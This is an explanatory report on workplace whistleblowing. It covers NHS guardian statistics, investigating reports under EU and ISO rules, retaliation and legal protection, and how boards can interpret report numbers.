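Cases rose more than fivefold in seven years and then levelled off. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, accounted for 33,609 of them in 2025/26. The trusts have roughly 1.5 million staff, so that is a little over 2 cases per 100 employees, about ten times the median reporting rate in ASIC's Australian sample. But guardians count many conversations that an Australian company would not log as whistleblowing. In 2025/26, 41 per cent of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 41 per cent involved workers' own safety or wellbeing, though a case can fall into more than one category.

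The number of patient safety cases nearly tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Their share of all cases fell because other kinds of case grew faster, so the fall is less worrying than it looks. A hospital board should look at the number as well as the percentage.

About one in eight cases brought to guardians is anonymous, compared with more than half of reports at a typical company with a hotline. People may be more willing to give their names to someone they can meet, and those who most want to stay anonymous may avoid guardians altogether.

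Nearly half of reporters in the ECI and Institute of Business Ethics surveys said they had experienced retaliation, but this figure is hardly comparable with the guardians' 2.9 per cent. Guardians record whether a case involves retaliation, while the surveys ask people to look back on what happened after they spoke up. If a nurse's shifts get worse two months after her case closes, the guardian may never hear about it, so the 2.9 per cent does not show that retaliation is rare.

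### More cases, less confidence

Staff became less confident about speaking up while guardians were getting busier. The NHS Staff Survey combines four questions about raising concerns into a score out of ten. According to the National Guardian's Office, the score fell from 6.45 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, its lowest in five years. Results worsened on all four questions.

| Type of concern | Feel safe raising it | Confident the organisation would act |
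|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Anything else that worries them | 61.5% | 47.6% |

At least 15% of staff must therefore feel safe reporting unsafe care but doubt that their employer would deal with it. A promise of confidentiality won't help them much unless they also see that earlier reports led to action.

Cases can rise while confidence falls, partly because the two concern different people. In a hypothetical trust with 10,000 staff, cases might rise from 200 to 230 in a year while the share of staff who expect the trust to act falls from 49 to 48 per cent. The trust would then have 30 more cases and 100 fewer confident employees, who may never have met the guardian.

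Falling confidence can also cause cases to rise. Guardians exist partly for staff who have already tried other routes, so a nurse who gives up on her ward manager may become a new case. If the guardian can't get her concern resolved, the nurse still counts as a case, but she may tell her colleagues that speaking up was a waste of time. Wider coverage explains only a little of the growth. Cases outside NHS trusts rose from 167 in 2019/20 to 4,161 in 2025/26, but those at trusts also more than doubled.

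In the latest year, cases fell by 1 per cent and confidence also fell. A single small drop could have many causes, including fewer problems. But a board that treated each year's rise as proof of a healthier culture now has less reason to do so.

The feedback figures need even more care because guardians received feedback in only about 28 per cent of cases. In 2025/26, 75.9 per cent of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again. The figure for all cases would be 93 per cent if everyone else had also said yes, and 21 per cent if none of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure depends heavily on the people who did not answer.

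Those people probably include staff who resigned, whose cases took a long time or who wanted nothing more to do with the process. Guardians may also be unable to contact people who reported anonymously. The figures leave out everyone who never approached a guardian. In March 2026, the National Guardian's Office published a review of temporary workers in which about six in ten felt that they had no voice in the NHS, and some feared losing future shifts if they complained.

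The share saying yes fell recently, while the share answering "I don't know" rose from 9 to 14 per cent. The share saying no was about 3 per cent in both years, so the fall does not mean that more people regret speaking up. The office introduced a new record-keeping system in April 2025, which may have affected the answers. A trust could learn more by asking people again six months after their case closes, when they know whether anything changed and whether anyone punished them.

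### Closing the National Guardian's Office

The National Guardian's Office closed on 30 June 2026, but the guardians remain. In July 2025 Penny Dash, a doctor who had reviewed England's patient safety bodies for the government, recommended that healthcare providers take over the office's responsibilities. She also recommended that related national work move to NHS England, which oversees the health service, and join its other work on listening to staff. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. Providers must publish the names of their guardians and arrange their training. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, will check trusts' arrangements. NHS England provides a basic training course, answers guardians' questions and collects data.

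There is a reasonable case for this. A hospital's own managers have to deal with an unsafe ward, and the survey results suggest that failure to act is now a bigger problem than a shortage of people to talk to. The old office could not order a hospital to fix anything. Many of those consulted also felt that its reviews of particular groups and organisations, which have now stopped, did not have the intended effect.

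Most objections concern independence and support. Health workers can make protected external reports to NHS England, and some people feared that guardians would hesitate to discuss a difficult case with a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep its advice to guardians suitably separate from that work. Others worried about the confidentiality of case data, or doubted that hospitals would provide counselling as confidential as the national service, which ends on 31 December 2026. Smaller organisations may also struggle to pay for further training. The risk is greatest for a guardian in dispute with her own chief executive, because she now depends on that employer for more of her support.

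The change also makes the figures harder to compare with earlier years. Organisations, rather than guardians, are now responsible for submitting the data. For 2026/27 the national collection covers only NHS trusts and the boards that plan local services, leaving out private providers and primary care, such as family doctors' practices. Organisations other than trusts supplied 11 per cent of cases in 2025/26, so the next national total could fall by up to a tenth even if just as many people speak up.

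## Investigating a report and protecting the person who made it

When an employee reports a problem to a hotline, a guardian or a compliance officer, someone has to find out whether she is right. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets deadlines and safeguards that each member state must write into its own law. ISO's whistleblowing standard is voluntary, and any organisation can use it.

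### The first week

Under the Directive, an organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the brake engineer reports on 1 September and gets an acknowledgement on 4 September, feedback is due by 4 December. If nobody acknowledges her report, the three months start when the seven days run out, and the deadline is 8 December. Feedback means telling her what the company has done or plans to do, and why, so the company can meet the deadline before it finishes its investigation.

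Whoever opens the report should check for conflicts of interest before anyone starts work. The Directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up. Neither the manager who signed the false test record nor an executive whose bonus depends on that quarter's shipments is impartial. Everyone working on the case should declare in writing any connection with the people or the product involved. According to Speeki's *ISO 37008*, a vendor's summary of a related standard on internal investigations, the investigators can report to someone outside their team who makes sure they stay impartial. In the brake case, this could be the chair of the audit committee.

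The next step is to decide how urgent the report is. ISO calls this triage, and it includes taking preliminary measures as well as setting priorities. Urgency depends mainly on how likely the wrongdoing is and how much harm it could do. Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023), a checklist from another vendor, adds whether the matter may be a crime and whether to tell the police or a regulator. A report that lifts are running on untested brakes should come before one about a padded expense claim, even if the first has a 10 per cent chance of being true and the second a 90 per cent chance. The company should hold back unshipped brakes and find out where the March batch went without waiting to learn whether the engineer is right.

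ISO also includes the risk of retaliation in this early assessment. The company should ask the engineer which people might suspect her of making the report and what they could do to her. It should keep a record of her latest appraisal, pay, shifts and duties so that it can later check whether anything has changed.

### Gathering facts and reaching a decision

In ASIC's sample of Australian companies, human resources was the usual investigator at 31 per cent, a dedicated whistleblowing officer or team at 21 per cent and the legal department at 17 per cent. Companies that relied on human resources took an average of 42 days, compared with 55 for legal departments and 65 for dedicated teams. Legal departments substantiated the highest share of reports, at 39 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for human resources. Legal departments may receive more cases with documentary evidence, and human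 resources more disputes between colleagues, so the difference does not prove that lawyers investigate better.

The investigator should first turn the report into questions that evidence can answer, such as whether the March batch went through the overload test before it shipped. She should then secure the records, including the manager's emails, before he knows about the inquiry. The repair firm's invoice would be especially useful because nobody at the company wrote it. She should interview the people with the least at stake first and the manager last, when she can put the evidence to him.

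The accused man may have an innocent explanation, such as a test on a borrowed rig. European Union rules give him the presumption of innocence, the right to be heard and the right to see his file. They also protect his identity as well as the engineer's. His access to the file could reveal who she is, yet the same rules forbid the company to disclose her identity, or anything from which someone could deduce it, to anyone but authorised staff without her explicit consent. The exception is when the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or a court case, and she should normally get a warning first. The investigator can avoid much of this difficulty by proving the case from records rather than relying on the engineer's word.

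Someone other than the investigator should then decide what the evidence shows. ASIC counts an allegation as substantiated if the company concluded that it was likely to be true, which is a lower standard than a criminal court applies. The decision should distinguish an allegation the evidence disproves from one the company could not resolve. If the rig's data are missing, for example, the company has not shown that the manager ran the test.

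### Correcting the problem and answering the reporter

As well as punishing the manager, the company has to test or recall the batch of brakes and find out why he could sign for a test that never happened. Disciplinary action was the most common result of a substantiated report at 42 per cent of ASIC's companies, and staff training was the most common at 24 per cent. Only 11 of the 134 companies had referred anything to a regulator or the police during the year, which surprised ASIC because many of the 134 work in heavily regulated industries.

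The engineer needs to know enough to judge whether the company dealt with her concern. The company could tell her that the batch had missed its test, that customers are replacing the brakes and that it has taken action against those responsible. She does not need to know what penalty the manager received. If the company finds that nothing was wrong, it should explain how it reached that conclusion and ask whether she has other evidence, for example that the borrowed rig was too small for these brakes.

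If she hears nothing, European Union rules allow her to report to a public authority, as she could have done at the start. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If it takes no appropriate action in that time, she can go public with legal protection. She can go public immediately, with the same protection, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Untested brakes in working lifts might well qualify.

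The last step is to check for retaliation, and one check soon after the case closes is not enough. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports in its assessment *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI checks once, 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case. A check at that point could catch a change of shifts but would probably miss a poor annual appraisal. A company could check after one, three, six and twelve months, comparing the engineer's position with the copy it saved and with how her colleagues have fared.

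Someone has to be responsible for these checks. In ASIC's sample, 7 per cent of companies had an officer whose only job was protecting whistleblowers, 79 per cent had added the duty to another role and 14 per cent had not assigned it to anyone. Counselling was the most common form of support, and 64 per cent of companies offered changes to a reporter's duties. The reporter should be free to refuse such a change, because moving her away from batch records against her will may itself be retaliation.

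### When the dispute is about risk

An investigator can use documents and witnesses to find out what happened with the false test record. Suppose instead that the company has run every required test, but the engineer thinks a new brake pad will fail in use. Her manager has seen the same data and disagrees. Neither is lying, and an investigator who looks for a culprit will find none. Closing the case as "unsubstantiated" would show only that nobody had broken a rule.

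ISO's definition of wrongdoing includes her concern, because it covers any action or omission that can cause harm, including future harm. Legal protection is less certain. The European Union's rules cover acts that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of certain EU laws. She could argue that selling a dangerous pad defeats the purpose of product safety law even if the pad passes every test, but a court might not agree.

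Settling this dispute requires an engineer who understands brakes and does not answer to anyone responsible for the product, rather than a human resources officer or a lawyer. At a small company, all the brake engineers may work for the same manager, so the company would have to ask a university, a testing laboratory or a retired specialist. The two sides should choose the expert together if they can. AIWI runs a similar service for AI workers, who can anonymously ask questions of independent experts they have helped to select.

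The expert can begin by asking both sides to write down what they agree on and what evidence would change their minds. Suppose the engineer thinks the pad will fail once in 1,000 emergency stops and the manager thinks once in 100,000. The company could run 3,000 stops on the rig. The chance of seeing no failures is about 5 per cent if the engineer is right and about 97 per cent if the manager is right, so a run without failures would be strong evidence for the manager's view.

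Even if everyone agrees on the failure rate, whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how many people the lifts carry, what other safety devices they have and what a better pad would cost. The board or an executive with authority over safety has to make that decision and sign it. The record should include the engineer's objection in her own words, and the company should reopen the question if brakes start failing in service.

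### How long investigations take

The companies in ASIC's sample took an average of 49 days to complete an investigation, while NAVEX gives a median of 28 days to close a case in 2025, up from 21 the year before. Much of this difference arises because a few very long cases raise an average but hardly change a median. When NAVEX instead calculates an average for each client, the middle client's is 42 days, much closer to the Australian figure.

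NAVEX also measures how long a case stays open in its software, which is not always how long the investigation lasts. Between 15 and 25 per cent of cases in 2025, depending on the subject, closed on the day they arrived, but NAVEX warns that some of these had only moved to another department, which was still investigating them. The median time open was 16 days for imminent threats, 36 for product quality and 68 for bribery.

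European companies seem to take much longer to close cases. Loveday's article for NAVEX, *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, gives a 2024 median of 69 days for organisations in Europe, compared with 21 worldwide. Many of the European cases must still be open after three months, so reporters there will often get feedback before the investigation has finished.

At the four companies in ASIC's sample whose investigations took less than three weeks on average, only 15 per cent of reports proved true. The rate was between 26 and 33 per cent in every slower group, with no steady rise as investigations got longer. Hurried investigators may miss evidence, but companies that receive mostly weak reports will also finish sooner. Four companies are too few to show which explanation is right. A company that closes most cases within three weeks could ask an outsider to re-examine a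 sample of the reports it rejected.

### Why one company can have three substantiation rates

The companies in ASIC's data substantiated an average of 24 per cent of reports that qualified for legal protection, while NAVEX's median for 2025 is 44 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that Australians make worse reports. NAVEX counts a partly true report as substantiated and leaves out cases that closed for lack of information. ASIC does not address either kind of case in its published definition, so companies may have treated them differently.

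Suppose a company investigates 100 reports. It finds 20 wholly true, 12 partly true and 40 untrue, and it cannot resolve the other 28.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly true, as a share of resolved reports | 32 ÷ 72 | 44% |
| Wholly or partly true, as a share of all investigated reports | 32 ÷ 100 | 32% |
| Wholly true only, as a share of all investigated reports | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

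The first row uses NAVEX's formula. From the same 100 investigations, the company could report a rate close to NAVEX's median or one below ASIC's average.

Substantiation rates also vary with the route a report takes. NAVEX's clients substantiated a median of 33 per cent of hotline calls, 39 per cent of web reports and 60 per cent of reports that arrived by other routes, mostly in person. Managers who pass on what they were told in person may already have checked part of the story, or may pass on only the reports they find convincing. Most of the Australian reports came by web page or hotline. Rates varied with company size as well. Among ASIC's companies with at least five qualifying reports, those with more than 5,000 employees substantiated 29 per cent and smaller ones 17 per cent.

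### How often reporters suffer for it

Nearly half of the people who had made a report in the ECI and Institute of Business Ethics surveys said they had experienced retaliation. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites older research by Near and Miceli that found rates between 6 and 38 per cent. Differences in who answered and what they counted as retaliation could explain much of this range.

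The European Union forbids many forms of retaliation besides dismissal, including withholding training, giving a bad reference, changing working hours, blacklisting someone across an industry and referring them to a psychiatrist. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of their connection with the reporter. ISO's definition of retaliation is broader and includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Under that definition, a company that lets the engineer's colleagues shun her is itself at fault.

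Official records cover only people who complained formally. The US Department of Labor decided 27,921 whistleblower cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56 per cent of them, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite. The other 44 per cent includes complaints that employees settled or withdrew, so it is not a success rate.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that keeping a concern inside the company does not guarantee safety. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk, but the figure could also be high because most people who speak up do so inside their organisation. If 95 per cent of reporters did so and everyone faced the same risk, 95 per cent of the cases would come from internal reporters.

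### Why companies confirm so few retaliation complaints

Companies rarely confirm retaliation when they investigate it themselves. NAVEX's clients substantiated only 16 per cent of retaliation complaints in 2025, the lowest rate for any subject it tracks. Such complaints also made up only about 3 per cent of reports at the median organisation in 2024, according to Loveday, and companies substantiated 18 per cent of them. At those rates, a company that received 200 reports would get about six complaints of retaliation and confirm about one.

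The rate may be low because many complaints are mistaken or impossible to prove. An employee who has just reported her manager will naturally suspect him of retaliating when her shifts get worse, even if everyone's shifts got worse that month. Whether he retaliated also depends on his motive, which managers rarely put in writing.

The other explanation is that companies investigate these complaints badly. The accused may be a senior manager whom the company wants to keep, and confirming the complaint could help the employee sue. An investigator may also accept any plausible business reason for a transfer without checking whether the manager had thought of it before the report.

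Both explanations are probably true, but difficulty of proof cannot easily account for the whole gap. Discrimination also depends on motive, yet NAVEX's clients substantiated 32 per cent of those complaints, twice the rate for retaliation. In the 2024 figures that Loveday cites, organisations in Europe substantiated 32 per cent of retaliation complaints, compared with 28 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region and 17 per cent in North America. She attributes the regional differences to how rigorously companies investigate and what employees regard as retaliation. A company can test the second explanation by having someone from outside management review its rejected complaints.

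### What the law protects

Suppose the engineer's company moves her to night shifts two months after her report, and she sues. If she had to prove that the report was the reason, she would need evidence of what her manager was thinking. Under European Union rules, she only has to show that she reported and that she suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, because it has to prove that it had proper grounds for the move.

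A reporter gets this protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it, even if it turns out to be wrong. An anonymous reporter whom the company later identifies has the same protection. An employment contract cannot take these rights away. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. The main gap is that the rules don't cover breaches of purely national law unless a country has extended them.

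Whistleblower protection in the United States depends on which law applies and where the employee reported. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of securities law. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the court rejected a broader reading that would have covered people who reported only inside their organisation.

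An accountant who tells her audit committee about inflated revenue and loses her job the next day therefore has no claim under Dodd-Frank. She may still have one under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects both internal and external reporters, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*. But the ruling gives her a reason to contact the regulator before or at the same time as her employer, which is awkward for companies that want to hear about problems first.

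Neither law is much help to an engineer who reports unsafe brakes, unless she can connect the problem with fraud. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid. A company's own promise not to retaliate may add little because, according to AIWI, such a policy creates no enforceable rights unless it expressly grants them and the employment contract does not cancel them. Some state laws add protection, as California's SB 53 does for certain staff at AI developers.

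When an employee reports to the legal department, its lawyers' duty is to the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that they do not have to pass her complaint to the government. Its general advice is to avoid internal channels, particularly those that lawyers run. That seems too sweeping, because an engineer who reports a dangerous shipment internally could get it stopped the same afternoon. She would do better to consult her own lawyer first if she has time, and to keep a dated record of what she reported, without taking documents she has no right to hold.

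### Whether protection brings in more reports

The effect of protection laws is hard to measure from real reports. If the number of reports stays the same after a new law, the law may have failed, or it may have encouraged reporting but also deterred wrongdoing, leaving less to report. Mechtenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the wrongdoing in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg, with 600 participants, almost all of them students.

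In each round, one participant played an employer who could earn more by harming a third person. An employee could report this to a prosecutor, who then decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could also earn more by replacing less productive employees. In one version of the game the employer could dismiss anyone, while in another the employer could not dismiss an employee who had sent a report.

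| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees reporting misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees reporting misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

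Protection led to more true reports, but many more false ones. The share of reports that were true fell from 71 to 58 per cent, and prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Protection did not make employers behave better. In a third version, employees who reported misconduct kept their jobs only if an investigation confirmed it. This led to less misconduct and far fewer false reports than protecting everyone who reported.

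Copying that third version into law would be a mistake. The employees in the game knew for certain whether the employer had misbehaved, and an investigation always uncovered the truth. The brake engineer has only an odd date and a repair log to go on. If she could keep her job only by being proved right, she would have good reason to stay silent until she was sure, and by then the brakes might be in use.

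The game also made lying unusually attractive. Less productive employees were almost certain to lose their jobs unless they were protected, and they could gain protection by making a false report without being penalised. Real laws require reasonable grounds for a report, and many punish deliberate lies, so false reports are probably much rarer outside the laboratory. The fall in investigations still suggests that a company that strengthens its protection also needs enough investigators to handle the extra reports.

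## Reporting to the board and interpreting the numbers

Directors seldom see an investigation, so they will learn about the lift brakes only if someone puts the brakes in the summary they receive.

### What directors should receive

The following list would suit most medium-sized and large companies.

| What directors receive | How often |
|---|---|
| Serious cases in full | At once to the chair of the audit committee, then at every meeting until resolved |
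| Reports about executives or directors | At once to the chair of the audit committee or, if the chair is accused, to another independent director |
| Number of reports by channel, subject and site, with earlier years for comparison | Quarterly |
| Open cases by age, with a reason for each one older than three months | Quarterly |
| Outcomes, including what the company corrected | Quarterly |
| Retaliation complaints, and the results of later checks on reporters | Quarterly |
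| Staff survey, test reports and exit interviews | Yearly |

California's SB 53 also sets a quarterly interval for the largest AI developers. But a report of a danger to life shouldn't wait for the next board meeting. If the engineer reports in early September and the board next meets in November, the company could keep shipping the brakes for two more months.

A full account of a serious case covers what the reporter alleged, what the company did in the first week, who is investigating and what is still unexplained. It leaves out the reporter's name and anything else that could identify them. Directors don't need to know, for example, that the report came from someone who opens batch records.

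Most companies measure how long cases took to close, so they can easily overlook the age of cases that are still open. Suppose 49 complaints closed in 20 days each, while a report about brakes has been open for 200 days. The average time to close is 20 days because it excludes the open report. PRI, an investor network, wants companies to monitor the number of pending cases and the length of their investigations, among other figures.

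*Good practices for handling whistleblower disclosures* (2023), a report by the Australian regulator ASIC, examined seven firms closely. Firms with few reports tended to give directors details of every one, without names, while those with many gave the total and details of cases above a set level of risk. Most companies could give directors details of every report. At the Australian median rate, a company with 5,000 employees can expect only about 11 reports a year, and a director could read summaries of them all in half an hour.

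At least one of the seven firms also told directors about every substantiated case in which the person at fault kept their job. This is an easy way to find out whether a company is sparing its best salespeople. Another useful practice was to combine whistleblowing figures with grievance and fraud figures for some readers, so that nobody could trace a small number back to one person.

The board report should include the number of reports about executives, even when it is zero, and someone other than the chief executive should present that number. Directors can also spend part of each meeting with the head of compliance, without other executives present.

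### What Australian companies tell their leaders

In ASIC's survey of 134 companies, 81 per cent reported on whistleblowing to senior management or a governance committee at set intervals, compared with 63 per cent of those with fewer than 1,000 staff. The table shows what the companies reported to senior management.

| Information | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Number of reports | 92% |
| Nature of reports | 84% |
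| Outcomes of investigations | 81% |
| Business units affected | 64% |
| Channels that received the reports | 54% |
| Number of reports outside the whistleblowing law | 43% |
| Time taken to resolve reports | 43% |
| Role and level of the people reporting | 39% |
| None of the listed items | 5% |

The list has no entry for retaliation complaints or for the rank of the people accused. Some of the 12 per cent of companies that answered "other" may provide this information, but probably most don't. Yet of the 75 companies with any report that qualified for legal protection, 24 had received at least one report that someone had mistreated a whistleblower.

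Only 39 per cent of all reports qualified for that protection. A company with 100 reports could therefore truthfully tell its directors that it had received either 100 or 39. Directors need both figures because whoever decides which reports to leave out may misjudge some of them.

Legal departments owned the whistleblowing policy at 32 per cent of companies, and compliance and human resources at 18 per cent each. Companies where human resources owned the policy tended to have lower reporting rates, and fewer of them offered a web page or full anonymity. The lack of a web page may explain the lower rates better than the choice of department. A company that wants to leave the policy with human resources could add a web page and see whether reports increase.

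Three in ten companies did not review whether their programme worked. The most common performance measure was the number of reports, which 61 per cent used, while 34 per cent used the substantiation rate.

### Britain's whistleblowers' champion

British regulators require each large bank to make one senior person responsible for its whistleblowing arrangements. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, introduced its rules in 2016 after a parliamentary commission criticised the industry's attitude to whistleblowing. *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, covers UK banks other than small deposit-takers, as well as many insurers.

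This person is the whistleblowers' champion, who oversees the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's policies, including those that protect people from retaliation. If the firm has non-executive directors, who do not help to run it, the FCA expects the champion to be one of them. Champions need enough authority and information to do the job and access to independent legal advice, but they don't have to handle reports themselves. The role usually goes to the chair of the board or of the audit committee, according to Sam Woods (2024), head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

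The firm must report to its board at least once a year on how well its whistleblowing arrangements work, without identifying any whistleblower. The PRA (2018) expects the champion to make sure it does. The report should include any employment tribunal cases involving whistleblowers that the firm has lost, but the firm can decide what else to include. A bank could therefore comply without telling directors how old its open cases are.

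Firms must also tell the FCA promptly when they contest a whistleblower's claim of retaliation or unfair dismissal at a tribunal and lose. A firm that settles every such claim before judgment has nothing to report under this rule, so directors should also ask about settlements.

In 2018 the FCA's *Retail and Wholesale Banking* review found that every bank it examined had appointed a suitable champion, but some were only then preparing their first annual report, about two years after the rules took effect. Other banks' reports contained too little information, particularly where there were few cases. The FCA requires a report however few cases there are, and a board with only two cases has good reason to ask why there are so few.

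Two banks in the review looked for retaliation without waiting for a complaint. At one, the champion contacted some whistleblowers to ask whether they had suffered since reporting. The other monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after the investigation.

The review did not measure whether champions made employees more likely to report. Champions depend on managers for much of their information, and managers don't always provide it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that 38 per cent of firms in a later FCA survey said their boards received no management information about non-financial misconduct, such as bullying and harassment. The 984 firms surveyed included many small firms and brokers that the champion rules don't cover, so the figure for large banks may be much lower.

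### Why reports can halve for opposite reasons

The number of reports that reach a channel depends on several things at once:

reports = employees × share who see a problem × share of those who report it × share of those who use the channel.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. In a year, 20 per cent see a problem, half of those tell someone, and a tenth of those who tell someone use the channel. The channel receives 5,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 reports. The next year it receives 25. The table shows three possible reasons.

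| | First year | Wrongdoing halves | Trust halves | Channel use halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who see a problem | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, tell someone | 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Of those, use the channel | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Witnesses who tell nobody | 500 | 250 | 750 | 500 |

The directors see only that reports fell from 50 to 25. If wrongdoing halved, they should congratulate the managers. If trust halved, there are now 250 more silent witnesses, and congratulating the managers would make things worse. If people have gone back to telling their supervisors, the fall may not matter much, as long as supervisors act on what they hear.

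The formula assumes that each witness sees one problem and reports it once. It also treats the shares as independent, although a frightened employee may avoid both her manager and the hotline.

An increase in reports is just as ambiguous. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) ask whether sexual harassment claims jumped in 2017, as the #MeToo movement grew, because there was more harassment or because people were more willing to report it. The number of claims can't answer that question. The FCA similarly warns firms that, in its survey of non-financial misconduct, a high number of incidents may mean that people speak up, and a low number is not necessarily good news.

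At smaller companies, a fall in the number of reports may be due to chance. A company that averages four reports a year will receive two or fewer in about a quarter of years, even if neither conduct nor trust has changed.

### Finding out which explanation is right

The most useful extra measure is a staff survey that asks whether people saw wrongdoing in the past year, whether they told anyone and whom they told. The company can use the answers to estimate each share in the formula separately. But 58 per cent of the companies in ASIC's sample had not asked employees in the past year about the programme or their willingness to speak up, so their directors would struggle to interpret a change in the number of reports.

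The survey doesn't have to be large to detect a big change. If 400 randomly chosen employees answer and 20 per cent have seen a problem, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A fall to 10 per cent would be obvious. The share of witnesses who told someone is harder to measure, because only about 80 of the 400 are witnesses and the margin is about 11 points. A fall from 50 to 25 per cent would still show up, but a fall from 50 to 45 could easily be chance.

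Survey questions also need to be about actual behaviour. The seven firms in ASIC's closer study measured trust partly by surveying employees on whether they were willing to speak up, but did not ask specifically about using the whistleblowing channels. An employee who challenges her manager in meetings could say she is willing to speak up and still be afraid to use the hotline.

Frightened employees may also hide what they saw when they answer the survey, as some of the Bangladeshi factory workers apparently did. A loss of trust would then look like a fall in wrongdoing. An outside pollster who never gives the company individual answers may help. The company should also compare the survey with evidence that doesn't depend on employees speaking up, such as returned products, audit findings and random inspections. If half as many employees as before say they saw skipped tests, but inspectors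 find just as many false batch records, the survey is probably wrong.

Test reports like those Soltes sent can show whether the channel has failed, but not whether employees trust it, because the tester has nothing to fear.

Exit interviews reach people a survey of current staff misses, including those who resigned because nobody acted on their warning. People who are leaving have less to lose by speaking up, though they may still need a reference. Few people leave each quarter, so exit interviews are better at uncovering a particular problem than at estimating how common problems are. The interviewer should ask directly whether the person leaving saw anything unsafe or dishonest, and should not be someone who reports to that person's manager.

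Nuclear operators take a similar approach to judging whether staff put safety first. *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, guidance for the American industry, tells managers to combine information from inspections, audits, workforce issues and employee concerns so that they don't rely on any single measure.

### When nobody reports anything

Directors can calculate how likely a year without reports is. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number for the year and e is about 2.718.

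At ASIC's median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, a company with 2,000 staff would average 4.4 reports a year and receive none in about 1 per cent of years. A company with 300 staff would average 0.66 and receive none in about half of years. The table also shows the chances of receiving none at 0.05 reports per 100 employees, the median rate for companies without a dedicated web page.

| Employees | Expected reports at 0.22 | Chance of none | Expected reports at 0.05 | Chance of none |
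|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.66 | 52% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 11% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 1% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 11 | Under 0.01% | 2.5 | 8% |

The calculation assumes that every company has the same underlying rate, which ASIC's own figures contradict. Seven of the 24 companies with between 1,000 and 2,499 staff (29 per cent) received no reports. Even if all 24 had only 1,000 staff, a common rate of 0.22 would leave only two or three with no reports.

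If reporting rates differ widely between companies, a year with no reports is strong evidence that a company's rate is low. Suppose half of all companies with 2,000 staff have a rate of 0.05 reports per 100 staff a year and the other half have a rate of 0.39, which averages 0.22. About 18 per cent of these companies would receive no reports in a year, and nearly all of that 18 per cent would come from the low-rate half. The absence of reports doesn't show whether the rate is low because staff are afraid, because supervisors solve problems early or because there is little to report.

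The other assumption is that reports are independent, but one incident may prompt several people to report. If every incident led to two reports, a company expecting 4.4 reports a year would expect 2.2 incidents, and its chance of a year with no reports would rise from 1 to 11 per cent.

A small company can learn more by looking at several years together. With 300 staff and a rate of 0.22 reports per 100 employees a year, directors can conclude almost nothing from one year without a report, but five such years in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. A director at a company that size can also ask staff in person whether they know how to report a concern.

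A larger firm that records no incidents for several years needs to explain why. In the FCA's survey, at least five London insurers with 250 or more staff had recorded no non-financial misconduct in three years. All the large firms surveyed averaged 16.5 incidents per 1,000 employees over that period. At that rate, a firm with 250 staff would expect about four incidents and have less than a 2 per cent chance of none. Insurers may have a lower rate than banks, but a board in this position should test the channel and survey its staff before it treats the record as reassuring.

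### Nearly two million reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest academic study of hotline records. NAVEX gave the researchers data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data included the category, handling and outcome of each report, but not the reporter's own words.

| Subject of report | Share |
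|---|---|
| Personnel matters, such as harassment and discrimination | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery and falsified company records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

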